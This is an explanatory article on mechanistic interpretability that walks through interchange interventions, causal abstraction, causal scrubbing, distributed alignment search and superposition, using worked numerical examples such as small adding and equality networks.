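# Interpreting neural network components that store several variables or continuous values

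## What it means to map a component to a variable

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has the network can follow every multiplication and addition, but according to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, such a record does not answer the questions people have about a network, such as whether it treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Several methods therefore match parts of the network to the variables of a short, readable program and test the match by experiment.

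The idea is based on an analogy with software. In June 2022, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared studying a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, which a computer can run but which contains no readable source code. The network's parameters, the numbers learned in training, correspond to the program's binary instructions, and the network's architecture corresponds to the processor. The activations, the numbers the network computes on a particular input, correspond to the program's memory. A neuron or "feature direction" (a fixed weighted combination of neurons) corresponds to a single variable in that memory.

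Olah argues that instructions make no sense without variables. The line y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Someone reverse engineering a binary has no variable names, and must first decide which stretches of memory belong together and then what each one represents. The same problem arises in neural networks, because a layer's activations form a list too long to understand as a whole. The task is easier in programs because most bytes hold one thing, partly because processors operate on bytes. Olah suggests that activation functions, the simple non-linear functions that a network applies to each neuron separately, often encourage a similar arrangement, with one feature per neuron, though he acknowledges that many neurons do not fit this pattern. The essay is informal and contains no experiments, so it does not show how to establish that a given part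 of a network plays the role of a given variable.

### Components and causal models

A network computes in layers, and the list of numbers it produces at a layer is an activation vector. Each number is the activation of one neuron. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Attention heads move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons process each token's vector. Both add their outputs to each token's residual stream, a running total that starts as the token's initial vector and passes through every layer.

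Any of these parts can serve as a component, the part of the network that an explanation is about. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options and describes a trade-off. A network has few layers, so an analyst can test them all, but each layer carries many kinds of information at once. Neurons are finer and still easy to list. Directions that combine several neurons may fit human concepts better, but there are infinitely many, and finding the right one requires learning weights that are not part of the network.

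The program is represented as a causal model, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant and recomputing everything downstream. A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as its variables, so an analyst can perform the same experiment on the program and the network and compare the results.

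### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network with one hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3, takes three numbers and always outputs their sum. We can't tell from the outputs alone how it computes the sum, because it might add all three numbers at once or in any order. The Stanford AI Lab post considers the hypothesis that the network adds the first two inputs to get an intermediate value S1, keeps the third input separately as w, and then adds S1 and w.

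An alignment is a claim about which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the program. Here it pairs S1 with L3 and w with L1, and leaves L2 unpaired. To test the pairing of S1 with L3, the analyst chooses a base input, [1, 3, 5], and a source input, [4, 5, 6], and works out what the program does on the base input when S1 is set to the value it has on the source input.

| Run of the program | S1 | w | Output |
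|---|---|---|---|
| Base input [1, 3, 5] | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Source input [4, 5, 6] | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base input, with S1 from the source | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The analyst then does the same to the network. She runs it on [4, 5, 6] and records the activation of L3. She runs it again on [1, 3, 5], overwrites L3 with the recorded number, and lets the network finish. This is an interchange intervention. The recorded number need not be 9, since the network may encode its intermediate sum on a different scale, but the output must be 14 if L3 corresponds to S1.

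Other outputs would be evidence against the pairing, and some would hint at what L3 does instead. An output of 9 would mean that the swap had no effect. The output would be 15 if L3 carried the total of all three inputs and the output depended on L3 alone. If L3 carried only the first input, the output would be 12, because a 4 would replace a 1. If it carried only the second, the output would be 11. In any of these cases, the network might still compute the sum of the first two inputs in another neuron or across several, and the analyst would have to test another alignment to find out.

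Nor does a single 14 prove much. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, who used the same example with different numbers, state the full requirement as an equation. In the labels used here, with **a** as the base input and **a′** as the source input, it reads

C(**a**; S1 ← **a′**) = N(**a**; L3 ← **a′**) for every **a** and **a′**,

where C is the output of the causal model, N is the output of the network, and the arrow means "takes the value it has on". If each input is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs to check. A corresponding equation must hold for w and L1.

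Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. When base and source are the same input, the intervention changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. IIA is stricter when the inputs differ. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, a network can answer every ordinary test item correctly and still have imperfect IIA.

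The success rate depends on which pairs of base and source inputs are used. If the base is [1, 3, 5] and the source is [2, 2, 7], the first two numbers sum to 4 in both, so the program predicts no change and even a neuron that does nothing would pass. Geiger and colleagues (2021) therefore calculated success rates only from interventions that should change the output.

### Information that is present but unused

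An older way to find a variable is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the variable's value from a component's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the variable, but the network may not use it.

In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues show the difference with a small network that also adds three numbers through three hidden neurons. One neuron holds the sum of the first two inputs, another holds the sum of all three, and the last holds the third input alone. The output copies the neuron with the full sum and gives the other two a weight of zero. On [1, 3, 5], the three neurons hold 4, 9 and 5. A probe would recover the intermediate sum and the third input perfectly and appear to confirm the two-step program. But replacing the 4 with the 9 computed on [4, 5, 6] leaves the output at 9, where the program requires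 14. For digits chosen uniformly at random, IIA for this neuron would be 6.7%, all of it from pairs in which the two intermediate sums are equal.

The same gap appeared in a real language model. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combined negation with quantifiers such as "every" and "no", and BERT reached 88% accuracy on the hardest version of the test. One variable in their causal model was the logical relation between the objects of the two sentences (between "bread" and "stale bread", for instance). Probes detected this relation at nearly every location examined, but interchange interventions found only a few locations where it affected the answer. The best was in the fourth layer, at the token for the adjective describing the first sentence's object. Even there, the causal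 model matched BERT only on a subset of the 1,000 examples sampled, so it explains BERT's behaviour only on that subset.

Attribution methods measure effects by scoring how much each component contributes to an output, but the score doesn't show what the component represents. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 using two neurons, one holding 3 + 4 and the other 5 + 2. Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, assigns 7 to both. Interchange interventions would distinguish the two, because changing the first two numbers in the source input changes what the first neuron passes on but doesn't affect the second.

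### Constructive abstraction

When every test comes out as the program predicts, the program is a constructive abstraction of the network. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives the definition in terms of an alignment with two parts. The first part sorts the network's neurons into cells that do not overlap. Each variable of the program gets one cell with at least one neuron in it, and any neurons without a role go into a leftover cell. The second part is a set of maps, one per variable, that translate the activations in a cell into a value of that variable. The program is a constructive abstraction if it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and then performs it on the program. In symbols,

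τ(L after i) = H after ω(i),

where L is the network, H is the program, i is an intervention on whole cells, τ translates states of the network into states of the program, and ω translates interventions.

Geiger and colleagues work through a case small enough to check completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The program computes whether the first pair matches (Y1), whether the second pair matches (Y2), and whether Y1 and Y2 agree. They set a network's weights by hand to do this, with the first four neurons of the first hidden layer forming the cell for Y1 and the other four forming the cell for Y2. With 81 possible inputs, the network and the program agreed on all 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping a single variable and all 531,441 for swapping both variables from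 separate sources.

To get from the network to the program, the analyst drops the neurons in the leftover cell, treats each remaining cell as one variable, and then merges values, so that many patterns of activity in the first four neurons count as "True". The merging must be consistent with what the network does next. If two inputs produced identical activations in the cell for Y1 but the program assigned them different values of Y1, no translation from activations to values could be right for both, and the abstraction would not hold.

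An abstraction can be far simpler than the network it describes. In the sum example, L3 may have a connection from the third input, and its activation may even correlate with that input, even though the program has no arrow from the third input to S1. The definition requires only that corresponding interventions on the program and the network give the same results.

Finding the cells is harder than checking them. The adding network has only three hidden neurons, but there are 12 ways to assign separate sets of them to S1 and w. For a layer of 100 neurons, there are about 5 × 10^47 ways. Researchers narrow the search with probes and attribution scores, which can suggest candidates but cannot confirm them. There may also be no correct cells to find. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shape task instead of setting its weights by hand, they matched it to the program only after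 rotating its activations into new coordinates using distributed alignment search.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test that keeps a variable's value fixed and predicts that behaviour will survive, rather than changing the value and predicting a new output. Any hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable. For the base input [1, 3, 5] and the two-step program, the analyst begins at the output and looks at the components that feed it. L2 has no role under the hypothesis, so its activation can come from any input picked at random. L3 stands for S1, which equals 4, so its activation must come from another input whose first two numbers sum to 4, such as [2, 2, 7]. L1 stands for w, which equals 5, so its activation comes from an input that ends in 5, such as [8, 0, 5]. The analyst then moves back a layer and repeats the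 procedure for whatever feeds each of these components. The third input to L3, for example, should not matter, so it can take any value. When she reaches the inputs, she runs the network forward with all the substitutions. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 9. She does this for many base inputs and compares the average error, known as the scrubbed loss, with the network's normal error. A large increase means that some activations are not interchangeable, although they should be under the hypothesis.

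*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* evaluates the method on small artificial programs whose workings were known in advance. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the experimenters scrubbed it under 24 hypotheses, one for each ordering of the digits. Hypotheses equivalent to the true order had a loss of about 0, and the loss grew as more intermediate sums were wrong. Shuffling the labels, the baseline for knowing nothing, gave a loss of 68.2.

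The test can also pass a false hypothesis. In another experiment, a model was supposed to say whether two bits differ, but it always returned the first bit and was wrong half the time. The hypothesis was that it returned the second bit. Scrubbing replaced inputs with others that had the same second bit. This corrected some answers and made as many others wrong, so the average error stayed at about 0.5 and the hypothesis looked perfect by that measure. Checking the input 01 would have shown that it was false, since the model returns 0 and the hypothesis predicts 1. The post recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs and being more cautious with models that do badly at their task.

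### Three assumptions

Interchange interventions on fixed groups of neurons are simplest when each component holds one variable, each variable has a separate place, and the network's values match the program's exactly. Constructive abstraction builds in the first two conditions by using non-overlapping cells, and the third by requiring equality in its definition.

A component may hold several variables. Mueller and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, which makes it polysemantic. Copying its activation from a source input changes all three kinds of information together, so an analyst cannot tell which of them caused a wrong output.

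Variables may have to share space because a component stores more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons can store two variables along perpendicular directions, but they have no third perpendicular direction for another variable, so swapping the third variable's value will also disturb at least one of the others.

A component's value may match its variable's only approximately. Suppose L3 encodes the intermediate sum slightly too low, so that the swap in the adding example produces 13.7. Under a strict count, this is an error, just as an output of 2 would be, even though L3 plays almost the same role as S1.

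## Finding several variables in one component by rotating its coordinates

Variables that share neurons may still be separable, because a network can store each one along its own direction, and those directions need not line up with the neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns these directions through training, and explained the idea with a network small enough to work through by hand.

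### Two variables across two neurons

The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer only rotates the point (x1, x2) by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1.8 | Answer |
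|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The program to match has a variable V1 that copies the first input, a variable V2 that copies the second, and an output that is true when both are true. The obvious alignment pairs V1 with the first neuron and V2 with the second. A test of this alignment uses [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source, and replaces V1's base value with its source value. In the program, V1 becomes true and V2 is already true, so the output is true. In the network, the first neuron goes from −0.34 to 0.60 while the second stays at 0.94. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs false where the program outputs true, and the alignment fails.

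Swapping only the first neuron fails because the second neuron also depends on the first input, so the swap doesn't change the part of V1 stored there. When the second input is 1, the second neuron's value is 1.28 if the first input is 1 and 0.94 if the first input is 0.

Turning the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates:

y1 = 0.94 h1 + 0.34 h2

y2 = −0.34 h1 + 0.94 h2

On every input, y1 equals the first input and y2 equals the second, so the analyst can now swap y1 alone. The base has coordinates (0, 1), and replacing its y1 with the source's value of 1 gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, a total of 0.08, and the answer "true", as the program requires.

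A different source shows more clearly that the swap does more than copy the source's activations. With [0, 1] as the base and [1, 0] as the source, the network outputs "false" on both. Swapping y1 as before produces (1, 1) and the output "true", and each neuron ends up with a value it didn't have on either input.

The failure of the first alignment would have been easy to miss, because swapping the first neuron gives the program's answer on 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source, an IIA of 94%. The swap should change the answer on only four of those pairs, and it gives the program's answer on three of the four.

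### How distributed alignment search works

In a trained network nobody knows the angle in advance, and the component may have thousands of dimensions. DAS represents the change of coordinates as an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the activation vector without stretching it. It then divides the rotated coordinates into groups. The first few coordinates might belong to one variable, the next few to another, and the rest to neither. Each group spans a subspace perpendicular to those of the other groups.

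A distributed interchange intervention swaps whole subspaces. With base input b and source inputs s1 to sk, one for each variable that the analyst wants to swap, the component's new activation is

R⁻¹ [ P0 R h(b) + P1 R h(s1) + … + Pk R h(sk) ].

Here h(b) is the component's activation vector on the base input, Pj keeps the coordinates in the group for variable j and sets the others to zero, and P0 keeps the coordinates that the analyst leaves unchanged. The analyst rotates the activations from every run, takes each variable's group from its own source and everything else from the base, and adds the pieces. She then rotates the sum back and runs the rest of the network with the result.

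Taking each variable from a different source input allows tests that a single source can't provide. In the two-neuron network, a researcher could run the base input [0, 0] while taking V1 from [1, 0] and V2 from [0, 1]. The network outputs "false" on all three inputs, but under the program the combined swap should give "true", and it does when the swap is made in the rotated coordinates.

The coordinates outside the swapped groups may include other variables of the program, along with activity that does not affect the answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as having a separate subspace for each variable and an extra one for activity that does not affect behaviour. The extra subspace corresponds to the leftover cell in constructive abstraction.

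To find R, DAS needs a large set of examples. Each consists of a base, one or more sources, a choice of variables to swap, and the output that the program gives after the swap. The training loss is

the sum, over all examples, of CE(network's output after the distributed swap, program's output after the same swap),

where CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives high probability to the output that the program requires. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss. The network's weights and the program stay fixed throughout, so training only changes which directions the intervention swaps. (In untrained networks with very large hidden layers, that freedom alone can raise IIA.)

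The training signal comes entirely from outputs, so a direction that carries the variable's value helps only if later layers respond to it, whereas a probe could use that direction either way.

The analyst still has to choose the program, the component and the number of dimensions for each variable, and keep the rotation matrix from getting too large. Rotating a 512-dimensional component takes about 260,000 parameters, which is manageable, but Geiger and colleagues calculated that rotating all of BERT's token vectors at one layer together would take 15.4 billion. They noted that the full matrix is unnecessary, since a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional component needs only about 512 × 2 numbers. Later work uses this smaller matrix; *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, describes DAS as learning a matrix with one column for each dimension of the subspace.

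DAS can only look for variables that someone has thought of. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) avoids this limit by dividing the whole activation space into subspaces from data alone, using a training objective called neighbour distance minimisation. The paper reports that most of the subspaces were interpretable and consistent, but that the division was not fine enough. A subspace could therefore still contain several variables.

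### Abstraction after a change of coordinates

Constructive abstraction cannot directly describe a variable that lies along a direction shared by several neurons, because its cells do not overlap. The solution is to rewrite the network in new coordinates and then apply the same definition.

The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives the theory behind this change of coordinates. In its version of the two-neuron network, the output weights undo the 20-degree rotation. In the rotated coordinates, the two hidden variables equal the two inputs, and the output is true when they sum to 2. The paper proves that an invertible change of coordinates like this always preserves the match between interventions on the original model and on the new one, so the rotated network is the same causal system described differently.

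Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, observe that earlier work had used distributed interventions without defining the kind of abstraction they were meant to test. In their definition, an invertible function turns the network into an intermediate model, and the program must be a constructive abstraction of that model. A variant requires only agreement on interchange interventions.

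An invertible function is allowed only if it maps inputs to inputs and the intermediate model has no loops. Rotating the neurons within one layer creates no loops because none of them depends on another. Mixing a neuron with a later neuron that it feeds into could produce a coordinate that depends on itself, leaving no clear order in which to compute the model.

Setting one coordinate of the intermediate model replaces the original neurons' mechanisms with new functions of the base input, whereas an ordinary intervention would replace a neuron's mechanism with a constant. In the first version of the two-neuron network, for example, fixing y1 at 1 makes h1 equal to 0.94 − 0.34 y2 and h2 equal to 0.34 + 0.94 y2, so both neurons still depend on the second input.

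*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a similar definition, based on an invertible function applied to the network's hidden states. It also gives a weaker definition that considers only certain interventions tied to the network's inputs. The weaker definition is closer to what a DAS experiment can check, because interchange interventions use only values that some input has produced.

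### Choosing the size of a subspace

A subspace that is too small leaves part of the variable in the base, as happened with the first neuron above, and one that is too large may carry other variables along in the swap. With the original method, the analyst has to train a separate rotation for each size she tries. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still lists this search as a requirement of standard DAS. A component with 1,024 dimensions has 1,024 possible subspace sizes, so in practice researchers try a few and may miss the right one.

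Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed Boundless DAS to learn the size together with the rotation, and used it to study how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, judges whether a price falls within a given range. Each variable gets a stretch of the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries. A mask gives coordinate number i the weight

σ((i − start) / β) × σ((end − i) / β),

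where σ is the sigmoid function, a smooth step from 0 to 1, and β is a "temperature" that controls how gradual the step is. Suppose the stretch starts at 0 and ends at 4.5. When β is 1, coordinate 4 has a weight of 0.61 and coordinate 5 has a weight of 0.38. When β is 0.1, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01.

During training, the intervention blends the two runs according to these weights. A coordinate with a weight of 0.61 takes 61% of its value from the source and 39% from the base. The blend changes smoothly as a boundary moves, so gradient descent can adjust the boundaries as it does the rotation. Wu and colleagues gradually reduce β during training, which sharpens the mask, and round every weight to 0 or 1 before measuring IIA.

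This saves the analyst from training once per size, but the learned subspace may be larger than necessary. The loss that Wu and colleagues give measures only agreement with the program's outputs and has no penalty for large subspaces.

A large subspace doesn't guarantee a working intervention. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic problems. The experimenters chose pairs of problems in which swapping the incoming carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. They trained on 1,024 pairs, tried four layers and two text positions, and compared three random seeds at the best location. The learned subspaces covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but IIA was 1.6% for one version of the model (1 of 64 test pairs) and 12.5% for the other (8 of 64).

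Those failures are evidence against the particular interventions that training found. They are weaker evidence that the model has no carry variable, because the variable might be in another layer, be spread over several tokens, or need more than 1,024 examples to locate.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on hierarchical equality, the task from the shape example, using random vectors of four numbers instead of shapes. The network had three hidden layers and reached 100% accuracy on vectors it had not seen in training.

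They compared three programs, all of which solve the task. The first, from the shape example, has a variable for each pair. The second computes a variable only for the left pair. The third stores the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the final step. For each program, they compared DAS with two ways of assigning variables to neurons. The brute-force search tried blocks of adjacent neurons, and the "nearest match" replaced each coordinate of the learned rotation with the neuron most closely associated with it. Guessing would score about 0.50.

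| Variables in the program | Best IIA with DAS | Brute-force search | Nearest match to neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The perfect score came from the first hidden layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. Each relation had eight dimensions, so the two subspaces together filled the layer. IIA was 0.97 with two dimensions for each relation and 0.88 with one, so most of each relation lay in a very small part of the layer. By the third layer, no alignment did much better than chance.

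These scores are the best of three training runs and are somewhat inflated because they were measured on the examples used to train the rotation. In the 16-neuron network, the program with only the left relation scored at most 0.90 with eight dimensions, even though the run with both relations had found an eight-dimensional subspace for the left relation that worked almost perfectly. Gradient descent probably settled on a poorer rotation, a problem that Geiger and colleagues addressed by repeating each run with different random seeds.

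The brute-force baseline was also weak. It tested 32 alignments of adjacent neurons, which took 31 seconds, compared with 502 seconds for DAS. Testing every possible group would take an estimated 6 × 10^8 seconds, or about 19 years. Some scattered group of neurons might therefore have scored much higher than 0.60.

The other task used BERT, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The program has one variable for the relation between the two differing words and another for whether the sentences are negated, and it reverses the relation if they are.

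DAS examined the vector of the marker token from which BERT makes its final classification. In the ninth of 12 layers it found a perfect alignment, with 256 of the vector's 768 dimensions for the word relation and another 256 for negation. The nearest match to individual neurons scored 0.51. (The brute-force scores printed for this task are identical to those for equality in all nine cells, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored.)

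Geiger and colleagues concluded that those 256 dimensions store the identities of the two words side by side, although the perfect score had seemed to show that BERT computes whether one word entails the other and stores the answer there. They reached this conclusion by keeping the first rotation fixed and training a second one within the subspace, to see whether half of it held the identity of one of the words. IIA for this smaller alignment was 0.97 or 0.98.

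Both results can be true if BERT stores the two words and compares them only in later layers. Suppose the base pairs "dog" with "mammal" and the source pairs "dog" with "poodle". Every dog is a mammal, but not every dog is a poodle. Swapping the whole subspace brings in both source words, and the later layers then compute the source's relation, so the output is the same as if the subspace had stored the relation itself. Swapping only the half with the second word also changes the answer, which would not happen if the subspace stored a single true-or-false relation.

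The same test on the equality network had the opposite result. When the researchers searched the left-equality subspace for the identity of the first object, IIA stayed at about 0.51. This supports their claim that the network had computed the relation and discarded the objects, although it only rules out the decomposition and size they tried. A subspace that passes every test for one variable may therefore hold several, and the only way to find out is to propose the smaller variables and test them too.

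### Matching all the variables at once

DAS finds a subspace inside a component but doesn't identify which component to search. In a language model with dozens of layers, the analyst has to train rotations for many combinations of layer, size and variable. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) propose narrowing the search more quickly by comparing all the variables with all the candidate sites at once.

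PLOT first computes a "signature" for each variable in the program and each site in the network (a neuron, a group of directions or a whole layer). For each pair of inputs, it swaps a variable and records how the program's output changes, then swaps a site and records how the network's output probabilities change. The signature of a variable or site is the list of its changes over many pairs. In the equality task, changing either relation flips the answer, but the two relations change on different pairs, so their signatures differ.

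PLOT then matches the signatures by optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from one set of points to another with the lowest total penalty. Each variable starts with an equal share of the quantity, and the penalty for sending some of it to a site is higher when their signatures are further apart. The result is a table of weights measuring how strongly each variable corresponds to each site. Standard optimal transport requires every site to receive its share, even if the site is irrelevant, so for networks with many irrelevant sites PLOT uses a version that lets sites go unmatched.

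For each variable, PLOT then keeps the sites with the highest weights and uses separate data to choose how many to swap and how strongly. It can also choose a layer first, then either search smaller parts of that layer or pass it to DAS. PLOT itself does not train a rotation.

Chang and colleagues compared the methods on hierarchical equality, on 4-bit binary addition by a small recurrent network, and on multiple-choice questions answered by Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers. The table gives PLOT's best version on each task.

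| Task | PLOT | DAS in the layers PLOT chose | Full DAS search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 0.993 in 3.9 seconds | not run | 0.997 in 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | 0.936 in 20 seconds | 0.991 in 15 seconds | 0.991 in 55 seconds |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.861 in 68 minutes | 0.875 in 25 minutes | 0.896 in 510 minutes |

On both of the larger tasks, using PLOT to choose the location and DAS to find the subspace was faster and more accurate on average than PLOT alone. It also came close to the full search's accuracy in a fraction of the time, mostly because it trained fewer rotations.

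The averages for the multiple-choice task combine two variables, the position of the correct answer in the list and the letter attached to it. Full DAS was much better at the position (0.922 against 0.764), while PLOT was better at the letter (0.958 against 0.870). A simpler method, which learns a mask over the principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), averaged 0.857 in 15 minutes, so PLOT's advantage as a stand-alone method on this task is small.

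The equality result suggests that the low brute-force score in 2023 had more to do with searching only adjacent neurons than with any need for rotated directions in this task. PLOT's candidate sites were single neurons, with no rotation, yet IIA was almost as high as with DAS. In one run it used six neurons for the left relation and five for the right. The strength setting equalled the number of neurons in both cases, which amounts to an ordinary swap if the neurons have equal weights. Chang and colleagues trained their own networks to the same design as the 2023 one, so this doesn't prove that the original network had such neurons.

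Rotated directions did help on binary addition. PLOT scored 0.792 when it swapped blocks of neurons and 0.936 when it swapped groups of principal components. In one run, the principal-component version found the three carries in the correct three time steps, using one, two and one dimensions. The neuron version needed eight, 16 and eight of the 16 available neurons.

Chang and colleagues also changed how they scored the small tasks. They tested each variable separately on pairs where the swap should change its value and on pairs where it should not, then averaged the two scores. Earlier work with DAS mixed both kinds of pair, which can inflate the score of an intervention that does nothing.

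### As many subspaces as dimensions

Rotation allows variables to share neurons as long as they don't share directions. Perpendicular subspaces of a component with d dimensions can have no more than d dimensions in total. If the variables need k1, k2, …, km dimensions, then

k1 + k2 + … + km ≤ d.

A component can therefore hold at most d variables in separate subspaces, and it holds that many only if each variable takes a single dimension, as V1 and V2 do in the two-neuron network. If variables take more dimensions, far fewer than d of them can fill the component. In the 16-neuron equality network, for example, the alignment with a perfect score left no dimension free for a third variable.

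Allowing non-perpendicular directions does not provide more coordinates, because an invertible linear map turns d coordinates into exactly d others. One coordinate can record more than one variable, but those variables cannot be swapped separately. For example, 2V1 + V2 has a different value for each combination of the bits V1 and V2, but a swap replaces the whole number and therefore both bits.

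Researchers can overlook the limit if they run DAS separately for each variable, as Chang and colleagues did for their comparison. In one of their equality networks, the best subspaces for the two relations had ten and four dimensions, both in the same layer of 16 neurons. The layer has enough dimensions for these subspaces to be perpendicular, but training them separately doesn't ensure that they are. When the variables outnumber the dimensions, at least some of the subspaces must overlap.

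## Storing more variables than a component has dimensions

A network can store variables along overlapping directions with little interference if it rarely needs them at the same time. The overlap is a bigger problem for interchange interventions, because swapping one variable also moves the activation partly along the directions of the variables it overlaps with.

A neuron can be polysemantic even when the directions that represent its concepts do not overlap. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, the other to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. The paper attributes such mixtures to the choice of coordinates, in which case a rotation like those that DAS learns could separate the concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025)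 mentions that random initial weights can also produce polysemantic neurons, even when the network has enough capacity to avoid them. Superposition is harder to undo because no rotation can separate directions that overlap.

### Why sparse features can share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained why a network might store more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents along a direction, so it can serve as a variable. They trained very small networks to compress a list of n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

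h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Here x lists the features' values, h is the compressed activation vector, each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is a list of adjustable constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the training data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error in recovering the features, weighted by importance.

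The simplest case stores two features in one dimension, in opposite directions, so that h = x1 − x2. The network recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, then h is 0.8 and the network recovers both correctly. But if both features are 0.8, then h is 0 and the network gets 0 for both. This works well only if the features are rarely active together.

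Without ReLU, the false reading of −0.8 would remain. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear network with m dimensions never benefits from storing more than m features, so it keeps only the m most important. The network with ReLU did the same when features were active on every input. As the features became sparser (zero more often), it stored additional ones in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important features.

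Sparsity helps because sparse features are rarely active at the same time. If three independent features are each active on 5% of inputs, only about 5% of the inputs with at least one active feature have more than one. If each feature is active on half of inputs, 57% do.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured the sharing as the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives:

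Ci = (wi · wi)² / Σj (wi · wj)²,

where wi is the direction of feature i and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has ½. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In their model, training gives the most important features a whole dimension each, ignores the least important, and lets those in between share.

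Both papers used artificial data whose features the researchers had chosen. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results would apply to real networks, and suspected that some of the neat geometry was specific to their toy model.

### A swap that damages another variable

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a component has two dimensions and stores three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

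w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (−0.5, 0.87), w3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

According to Elhage and colleagues, this is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. Each feature has a capacity of ⅔. To read a feature, the network multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. ReLU then sets negative readings to 0.

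The base input has only feature 2 active, and the source input has only feature 1 active. To swap feature 1, the analyst replaces the base's coordinate along w1 with the source's.

| Activation | Coordinates | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, feature 2 active | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Source, feature 1 active | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
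| Base after the swap | (1, 0.87) | 1 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Features 1 and 2 both active | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

A causal model with a separate variable for each feature predicts that features 1 and 2 will both be 1 after the swap. Feature 1 reads 1 as predicted, but feature 2 has fallen from 1 to 0.25. If the rest of the network then gives the wrong answer, the analyst may wrongly conclude that w1 is not the direction for feature 1.

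The base's coordinate of −0.5 along w1 is part of how the component stores feature 2. Overwriting it with 1 moves the activation by 1.5 along w1. Each unit of movement lowers the reading of feature 2 by 0.5, so the reading falls by 0.75. A swap can change this reading even when feature 1 is inactive on both inputs. If the source has no active features, its activation is (0, 0), and the swap replaces −0.5 with 0. The reading of feature 2 then falls from 1 to 0.75, although the causal model predicts no change.

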